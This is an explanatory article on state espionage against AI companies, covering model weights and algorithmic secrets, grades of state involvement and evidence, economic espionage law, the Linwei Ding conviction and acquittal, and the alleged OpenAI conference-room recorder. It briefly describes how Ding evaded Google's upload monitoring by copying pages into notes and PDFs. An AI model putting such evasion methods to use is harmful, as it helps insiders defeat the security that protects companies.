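# State Espionage Against AI Companies and AI Research

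## What states want from AI developers and how espionage claims are graded

State espionage is the secret collection of information by or for a government. Governments spy on each other and on foreign organizations whose technology they want, which now include AI companies and university AI laboratories. Stolen research can help a country close a technical gap without paying for the work or waiting for it, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), an account of a July 2026 congressional hearing. Frank Cilluffo, a former US homeland security official, told the hearing that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), would now be "looking at frontier model companies", the firms that build the most capable AI.

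US officials accuse China most often. According to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), The New York Times also named Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors in December 2026, drawing on court records and more than 20 interviews.

People use the word "espionage" for events as different as an intelligence officer running an agent inside a company and an engineer taking files to a better-paid job abroad. To tell such cases apart, a reader needs to know what left the company, how far a government was involved, and how good the evidence is for each.

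### What a developer holds

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists the layers of the "AI technology stack" as chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services and networking; data pipelines and labelling systems; the models; the security measures around them; and the applications. Spies also pursue plans and people, which are not on the list.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The research organisation RAND (2024) described them as an AI company's crown jewels because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who has the weights pays none of that and needs only computers to run the model and its architecture,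 the structure that the numbers fit into. An expert might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The files can reach terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing the transfer. But copying leaves the original unchanged, and SecurityWeek pointed out that a company may never learn of the theft.

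Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building, training or running AI models more effectively. They include new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply, according to a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Between 2012 and 2023, such methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They are hard to guard because a valuable idea can fit into a few lines of code, and an outsider can pick it up from a screen or a chat at a party.

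Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which newer models will overtake. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of their own later models far more useful. A country with a strong AI industry therefore has more to gain from methods than a country without one, which would do better to steal weights, or to steal methods and sell them.

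Stolen chip and data-centre designs can help a rival build its own hardware or get thousands of chips to work together on one training run, but the rival still needs a factory to make the chips. Training data is less valuable to steal. RAND noted that developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can do the same. Stealing it mostly saves the labour of collecting, cleaning and labelling. Data that a company paid experts to write is harder to replace.

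Developers' plans include release dates, chip purchases, security arrangements and positions on regulation. A government that knows them can time its own investments and prepare for negotiations. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that, according to the security firm Proofpoint, a China-aligned group had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The United States has a similar interest, and in NSPM-11 the White House told US intelligence agencies to prioritise collection on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness.

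Staff know much of this and have working passwords. A state can hire them, charm them or threaten them. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people with false identities had applied for jobs there. It also said that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined.

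### The main routes

ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from a US technology think tank, divides Chinese collection in the United States into outside attacks, sponsored insiders, and state-owned firms that hire people who know trade secrets. Across all states the list is somewhat longer:

- An insider, meaning an employee or contractor, uses legitimate access to take information.
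- Hackers break into a network, often after a deceptive message has won them someone's password.
- A recruiter or rival firm hires people for what they know about their last employer.
- An applicant with a false identity gets a job in order to gain access.
- A talent programme or academic exchange brings an expert abroad, and confidential work comes too.
- An investor or business partner obtains technical information as part of a deal.
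- Someone plants a microphone, or befriends an employee under a pretext.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, does not require infiltrating the company, because the product supplies the outputs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets and consulted 20 specialists about them. The specialists rated the methods that work through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. These ratings are expert judgments of feasibility and don't measure how often attackers have used the methods.

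### Four degrees of state involvement

A government can stand in four relations to a theft:

1. *Ordered*: a state body told someone to do it, or its own officers did it.
2. *Sponsored*: a state body gave money, tools or promises beforehand, without directing the particular theft.
3. *Rewarded*: the state had no part in the theft, but afterwards paid or promoted the thief for what the thief brought.
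4. *Stood to benefit*: the state did nothing, but the theft served its aims.

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies 300 files of chip software to a private drive in March and joins a start-up in another country in October. These facts may amount to theft of trade secrets, but none of them involves a government.

Suppose the start-up's home government has named AI chips as a national priority. That government then stood to benefit, but this is easy to establish, since almost any government would welcome a successful chip company.

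To grade a claim "rewarded", an investigator needs evidence linking a payment to the theft. A prize that a state fund gives the engineer in December would provide that link if the application listed the copied software as the engineer's contribution. A grant open to every chip start-up would not be enough.

For the label "sponsored", it matters whether the fund made its offer before the engineer copied the files. The investigator finds a contract from January, two months before the copying, in which the fund promises the engineer a laboratory in return for working chip software. This supports the label even though the fund named no files and gave no instructions.

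The case becomes "ordered" if the engineer's phone holds messages from an intelligence officer, sent before March, that ask for those files.

Each step up requires evidence that is harder to get. National priorities are public, while an officer's messages may exist only on a phone or in a foreign archive. When investigators find no order, there may have been none, or they may have been unable to see it.

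Lawyers and analysts draw the line in different places. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, put it high. A state answers for its own organs, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. On the majority view, "control" means control over the specific operation from start to finish. Funding hackers, giving them tools or tolerating them is not enough. Nor is approving of the act afterwards or passively benefiting from it, unless the government clearly adopts the act as its own. Of the four degrees, then, only "ordered" reliably makes a theft the state's own act in international law. (US law on economic espionage asks something else, namely what the thief intended or knew.)

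Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) argues that, for policymakers, "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?", and that governments should hold nations responsible for major cyberattacks from their territory. Healey's spectrum of state responsibility runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated" (TaoSecurity, *Spectrum of State Responsibility*, 2012). *Cyber Red Flags*, from the think tank interface, uses that spectrum and counts everything from "state-encouraged" upwards as "state-backed". An operation can therefore meet the think tank's definition of "state-backed" even if no state is legally responsible for it.

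Totals of espionage cases are loose in the same way. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) presented 274 documented cases of Chinese espionage worldwide since 2000. The perpetrators included government agencies, the military, state-owned companies, private firms, individuals and some universities, so the total doesn't show how many of the thefts a government ordered.

### How well supported a claim is

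Attribution is the judgment that a particular person, group or state was behind an act. Five labels describe how far a claim has got.

*Proved in court* means that a judge or jury found the claim true, or that the defendant pleaded guilty. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI infrastructure.

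*Charged* means that prosecutors have made a formal accusation, not that a court has found it true. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer and a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. IANS reported that prosecutors have not charged him with acting for any government, though they say their investigation continues. Each claim in a case is labeled separately, so the alleged recording is "charged" while Saudi involvement has no label.

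*Attributed by a government* means that officials have publicly named a culprit outside court. They often state their confidence in phrases such as "highly likely", but Chen and colleagues found no state that accepts a legal duty to publish its evidence. Accused states use this to dispute the charge. After NATO blamed China for the Hafnium hacking campaign, a Chinese spokesperson replied that the published technical details were not "a complete chain of evidence". ORF America (2023) put this response down to the lack of agreed standards of proof. A guilty government would say the same as an innocent one, so the denial is little evidence either way, but the complaint is fair in one respect, because outsiders cannot check evidence they have not seen. The Chinese lawyers in Chen's group warned that accusations without published evidence raise the risk of blaming the wrong state. Their European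 colleagues answered that international law sets no specific standard of proof outside the courts.

*Attributed by a private firm* covers judgments like Proofpoint's, which security companies make by comparing an attack's tools, servers and targets with those of earlier attacks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI has improved the work of every kind of attacker. An attribution is more credible when several firms agree on it. MERICS's *Here to stay*, a study of Chinese hacking, counts only hacks that several firms attributed, or that a democratic government attributed and gave reasons for. It adds that its data probably undercount attacks by democracies, including the United States.

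*Reported from unnamed sources* is the weakest label. A Google engineer told The New York Times anonymously that a woman had approached him in a New York gym, and that Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account, which makes it more likely that the meeting happened but does not establish who sent her, if anyone did.

A claim's grade does not rise because important people repeat it. In November 2026, three House committee chairmen described a technology executive as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. Their description relied on press reports and added no evidence. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated".

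| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict or guilty plea | The defendant committed the crime, with the intent that the law requires | That a government ordered it, unless the court had to decide that |
| Charge | What prosecutors allege, and some of their evidence | That the allegation is true |
| Government attribution | Whom officials blame, and how sure they say they are | That the secret evidence is sound |
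| Private firm's attribution | Technical links between attacks | Who gave the orders |
| Report from unnamed sources | What people told a journalist | That those people are right |
| State plan or policy | What a government wants | That anyone stole to get it |
| Collection of known cases | Patterns among thefts that came to light | How many thefts there were |

The table has no row for nationality or ancestry because they are not evidence. Many colleagues who share a thief's nationality or ancestry took nothing. If the invented engineer had been born in the start-up's home country, the case would stay at the same degree. The January contract would move it from "stood to benefit" to "sponsored" wherever the engineer was born.

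## Economic espionage law and the Linwei Ding case

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 lets American prosecutors charge someone who steals a company's files with theft of trade secrets. They can also charge the thief with economic espionage if he meant to help a foreign state or knew that the theft would do so. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of both offences, but in August 2026 the judge acquitted him of economic espionage and let the theft convictions stand. There was strong evidence that Ding stole the files, but too little that he did so to help China's government.

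### The two offences

Section 1831 of the Act defines economic espionage, and section 1832 defines theft of trade secrets. Both cover stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without permission, and knowingly receiving a stolen one. They differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind. The table is based on the charges in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding and the maximum penalties in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

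| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief means to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent (knowing that it will benefit is enough) | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The thief intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner |
| Maximum per count, for a person | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

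Section 1839 defines a foreign agent as an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. It defines a foreign instrumentality as any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A state-owned chipmaker would normally meet the second definition, but a private start-up would not meet it merely because it is in China or works in a field that the government wants to develop.

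Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that a government ordered, sponsored or rewarded the theft. They must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a government, not just that a government stood to benefit.

### Earlier prosecutions

In the best-known earlier cases, prosecutors could show that the defendant had dealt with a state body. Chinese aviation officials had sent lists of technical questions to Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer. In 2009 a judge sitting without a jury convicted him of economic espionage over documents about the Space Shuttle and a rocket. Yanjun Xu was himself an intelligence officer, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, according to the Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. A jury convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit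 economic espionage.

Prosecutors said that between 1998 and 2011 Walter Liew, a California engineer, signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply the state-owned Pangang companies with DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. His conviction in 2014 was the first by a federal jury for economic espionage, and an appeals court upheld it three years later, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

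Prosecutors had much more trouble with the buyers. They charged the Pangang companies in 2012, the first time they had used the Act against a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the companies argued for years that prosecutors had not properly served them with a summons, and then that they had a foreign state's immunity from prosecution. They lost on immunity in 2021 and again in 2025, partly because the law on sovereign immunity defines "instrumentality" more narrowly than the Act does and requires direct majority ownership by the state.

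The trial finally opened on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charges "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring them again, and the judge agreed the same day. The department gave no reason. Sidley's lawyers, as outside observers, pointed to the difficulty of proving decades-old conduct that crossed borders. The dismissal alone does not show whether the companies were guilty. In 2024 another judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker.

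The earlier case most like Ding's involved Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer who sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies and universities for private businesses. According to Midpage's summary of the appeal, *United States v. Zheng*, he was convicted of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and sentenced to 24 months, but was not convicted on several other counts. The appeals court held that section 1831 does not require coordination by a foreign government.

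### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. By 2021 a recruiter was putting Ding forward for jobs at Chinese companies. The Wire China reported in its account of the trial that most of these approaches failed. One company thought Ding had too little experience developing chips.

In May 2022 Ding spoke to Yuan Ye, chairman of the Beijing start-up Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from a Google laptop to a personal Google Drive account. Rongshu offered Ding the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. Ding continued to upload files until 2 May 2023.

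Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on a laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them. A Google security employee testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software looked for. The software was also recording about six million uploads and downloads a day.

Ding took 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets, which they sorted into seven categories. Three categories concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs itself: the chip's main components, the machines and systems that use it, and the software that manages them. Two concern Google's machines and software for graphics processing units, the AI chips it buys from another company. The other two concern the hardware and software of the SmartNIC, a custom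 card that moves data quickly across a network. None of the seven consists of model weights.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell software for running thousands of AI chips as one machine. MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, took a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors said Ding had also deceived MiraclePlus by setting up an email account in a Google vice-president's name and using it to answer a reference request. In November Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide placed him among "fewer than 10 people worldwide" who could build such a system.

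Google nearly missed all this. An intern swiped Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. In early December 2023, Google's security team noticed a newer upload of 66 files and questioned Ding by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. In late December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Google then searched Ding's activity logs and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

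Accounts differ on how many charges Ding first faced. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) says seven, but the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contains four, all for theft of trade secrets. The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage.

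### Whether the documents were trade secrets

Both offences require a trade secret. Under section 1839, information qualifies only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

Unpublished model weights on a restricted server should easily meet both conditions, but weights released for anyone to download meet neither, however much they cost to train. A training method qualifies while the company keeps it secret, but not once its researchers have published it. The Act also allows a rival to work out the method independently or reverse-engineer it from a lawfully obtained product.

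Knowledge that an engineer gains on the job is harder to classify. In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library, then asked whether there were any confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were covered, "but knowledge is not" after a person leaves the job. This is roughly correct as a statement of the law, since employees can generally take their skills and general knowledge with them when they leave, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

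At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents failed the test. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), they said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google had published some of the information in patents. Google had also marked a cartoon "Confidential". The defence also disputed the documents' value, comparing each one to a piece of a complex puzzle, and its expert witness called it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

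Prosecutors answered that Google had guards, badge readers, network logs and confidentiality agreements, and that it restricted the sensitive material to staff who needed it for their work. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that 160,000 people could open some of the documents. But the Act requires only reasonable measures, and a company can share a secret widely among people who have promised to keep it. The government's experts also said that a rival could benefit without having the whole system. With the documents, Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process", on which Google had spent over ten years.

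The jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, and they found Ding guilty in all seven categories. On 29 June 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge's finding of "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files. The finding is enough for section 1832, which covers a benefit to anyone other than the owner, but it left open whether Ding had also intended to benefit a state.

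### Why the espionage convictions failed

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage counts dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that Ding had not disclosed the secrets to one. Judge Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Section 1831 does not mention sponsorship. It requires only that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, even if no benefit follows. The benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as financial.

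Judge Chhabria let the counts proceed because of an internal memo about marketing Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments. If Ding intended to serve such customers, he could have intended to benefit the state. Chhabria was much less persuaded by prosecutors' argument that Ding knew of China's AI plans and wanted to advance them, and called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. Prosecutors would have to show a benefit to the government, not just to China as a country.

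On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, so pages that still use that description are out of date.

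A judge can overturn a jury's guilty verdict and acquit only if the evidence is too weak for any rational jury to convict, even when read in the prosecution's favour. Chhabria found it that weak, for reasons that are clearest alongside the dates.

**When the intent had to exist.** According to the Ninth Circuit's *8.141A Economic Espionage*, a model instruction for juries, the defendant must have intended or known that "his actions" would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. The actions here were the thefts, which prosecutors dated between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. Yet the evidence that connected Ding to the Chinese state came from the following autumn and winter:

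| Date in 2023 | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| Early November | Reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus's founder took part |
| The next day | Met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing |
| 17 November | Circulated slides that cited national AI policies |
| 24 November | Listed Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company, among prospective customers |
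| December | Applied to a Shanghai talent programme |
| 14 December | Had a company memo that planned sales to government agencies and universities |

A talent programme is a state scheme that offers money, posts or laboratories to attract experts from abroad. Ding applied to one run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, and promised in his application to help China build "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". This is the closest evidence to a stated wish to help the state. But he wrote the application about eight months after the last theft he was charged with, and it is not evidence that the programme had promised or paid him anything.

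Prosecutors asked the court to infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding already planned in May 2022 to steal the files, start a company, and make it succeed by working with Chinese state bodies. Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could conclude that Ding had planned in advance what he later did. Chhabria replied that this was "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

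Prosecutors inferred that Ding already planned to sell to the state in May 2022, but they had no message or document from that time showing such a plan. He was then looking for a job at someone else's company, Zhisuan did not exist, and he had nothing to sell. The inference was not absurd, since people often plan things long before they do them.

In December 2023, Ding downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to a personal laptop. By then he was dealing with state bodies, so treating the download as a new theft would have solved the timing problem. Chhabria did not accept that it was a new theft, because each upload had taken new information from Google, while the download only moved files Ding had already stolen "to a different medium".

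The prosecutors weakened their case by changing how they described the uploads and downloads. In May, one of them called these two instances of the same crime. In June, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, another called them different means of committing one continuing crime. The judge also said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, made the same complaint. He argued that prosecutors could have said at trial that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the files, and that it was too late to change their case after the verdict.

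**Helping a Chinese company was not enough.** Rongshu and Zhisuan were private start-ups, and MiraclePlus was a private investor. Intending to enrich them counts as intending to benefit a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns or controls them, or is tied to them in another way that the Act lists. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the August ruling, in which Chhabria found no sign at the trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in the government the secrets. The judge found that, at most, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

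Selling to a state can still be economic espionage. In 2025 the same judge had accepted that providing services to government bodies could count as a benefit to them, and Liew went to prison for selling secrets to state-owned companies. But Liew was under contract to those companies while he supplied the secrets, whereas Ding sought state customers only after he had taken the files.

Ding's incompetence may have helped him too. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a description that does not suggest a long-standing plan to serve a government. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, similarly conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent in other cases.

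The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove the intent, but it does not establish what Ding was thinking in 2022. The trial evidence indicates that the Chinese state stood to benefit from the theft, but it does not support any greater state involvement.

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria also said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department had by then ended the China Initiative, its programme against economic espionage and related offences linked to China. Chhabria nevertheless allowed the charges to go to trial, where Boome told the jury that starting a business in China, or wanting China to succeed, is not a crime. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

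Ding's case might have gone differently under some other countries' laws. South Korea keeps a list of national core technologies, and prosecutors there must show that a leaked technology was meant for use abroad, but not that a foreign government would gain. If Google's chip designs had been on such a list, Ding's plan to rebuild Google's platform in China could have been enough. Taiwan also protects a list of core technologies. Since 2022 it has had one offence for stealing such secrets for a foreign state or an organisation that the state controls, and a lesser one for stealing them to use abroad. Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law covers spying out trade secrets for foreign organisations or individuals as well as governments, and the law firm Schwegman has described what it believed to be Shanghai's first case under the article. Britain's National Security Act 2023 is closer to the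 American law. It carries up to 14 years in prison for taking trade secrets, but the thief must have acted on behalf of a foreign power or intended to benefit one, so prosecutors would have had much the same difficulty proving a link to a foreign government as they did in San Francisco.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeal

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but some other accounts give $25,000, and the discrepancy is unresolved. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count, and the prison term is half of Zheng's.

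Seven weeks later, on 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the targets were Zhisuan and four companies and funds connected with MiraclePlus. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which allows sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government had first used that law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

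Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds. The order freezes the fund's property under American jurisdiction, restricts loans from American banks, and forbids transactions with the fund except for importing goods. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing expressed strong opposition.

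Officials can impose sanctions without convincing a jury or showing that a foreign government was involved. The sanctions therefore do not reverse the acquittal, and they are not evidence that Zhisuan or MiraclePlus acted for the Chinese state. Prosecutors themselves said that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus, one of the sanctioned firms.

Ding is appealing against the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors could appeal against the acquittal because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* noted that they would face a demanding standard. MLex's October report mentioned only Ding's appeal.

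## Other insider cases at AI and self-driving companies

American courts have handled several other cases involving insiders at AI and self-driving companies. No judge or jury has found that a government took part in any of the cases below. Prosecutors mostly charged plain theft of trade secrets. The case against a former OpenAI engineer has prompted the most talk of spying, but it consists of a single eavesdropping charge.

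### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. It was plugged into a USB port on the television and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

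Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) and Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, set out what prosecutors allege in the complaint:

- Before 28 September, Alfozan made several searches in a productivity tool. He looked for the addresses of OpenAI's buildings, the capacity of meeting rooms, calendars, and "leadership and exec" locations.
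- Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked about building a "continuous audio recorder", improving "live listening" and encrypting a memory card.
- On 27 and 28 September, someone used the same account to ask about the specific device, including its MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware.
- Security cameras filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery.
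- On 5 October he entered the room and seemed to check behind the television. Security staff also opened an unattended bag in another room that day and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

The bag is the strongest evidence because it connects Alfozan to a recorder of the same kind. The chatbot questions connect whoever typed them to the device, but the account was linked to his wife. There are no reports that prosecutors have charged her. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing Alfozan planting a recorder. That goes further than the complaint, and OpenAI had by then had the first recorder for five days.

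According to the Justice Department, people regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials described the recording as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. OpenAI used its own models to investigate the device and then fired Alfozan. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he was after conversations between executives, which are hard to obtain by copying files.

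The charge is easier to prove than theft of trade secrets. Federal wiretap law forbids using a hidden device to intercept, or try to intercept, other people's private conversations, whatever they are about. So jurors would not have to decide whether Alfozan recorded trade secrets or who else was going to hear them. He faces up to five years in prison, but a conviction would not settle the question of Saudi involvement.

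In October, prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail, alleging that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a planned AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes a message that the royal allegedly sent in May: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

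They also cited Saudi help after the arrest. The Saudi consulate offered to work with a bail bonds firm to help fund Alfozan's release. Prosecutors said that a Saudi military official had bought business-class tickets home for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Lawyers for both sides said that Alfozan's wife had left earlier than scheduled on the government's ticket, so it is unclear which tickets she used.

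None of this is strong evidence of state espionage. Companies and governments everywhere are trying to hire AI engineers, so it is not unusual for a royal to want one. The consulate's offer is even weaker evidence, because Saudi officials have helped citizens out of American jails in cases that had nothing to do with spying. In 2016 the consulate put up $100,000 in bail for Abdulrahman Noorah, a student in Oregon accused of killing a teenager with his car. The Oregonian reported that Noorah disappeared shortly before his trial. That precedent is a good reason to worry about flight, but it is not evidence of why someone hid a recorder at OpenAI.

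Prosecutors did not commit to a motive. They argued that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They called the matter a national security concern and said more serious charges might follow. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, had also implied that national security was at stake.

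To support the label "sponsored", prosecutors would need evidence such as a message, sent before the recorder was put in place, that made the job depend on information from OpenAI. The label "ordered" would require an official's request for the recordings. The line prosecutors quoted from the WhatsApp exchange was about a job. Since they had every reason to present their most damaging material, this is some evidence that they had nothing worse at the time, though investigators do withhold evidence.

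The same US Attorney's Office has previously charged people with acting as Saudi agents. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors alleged that the defendants took private information about Twitter users and gave it to Saudi officials. Prosecutors have not alleged that anything from OpenAI reached the Saudi government.

On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court and citing the Saudi government's offer of a "possibly limitless" amount of money. In November Alfozan pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer, David Rizk, asked again for his release. Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release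 of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

This account of the concession comes from a defence lawyer, and "no new evidence" does not mean there is no evidence. Still, six weeks after the arrest, prosecutors had Alfozan's devices and had not added a charge. They replied that Rizk was presuming "without support" that the investigation was over. IANS reported that they have also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer and say that what he meant to do with them "remains under investigation".

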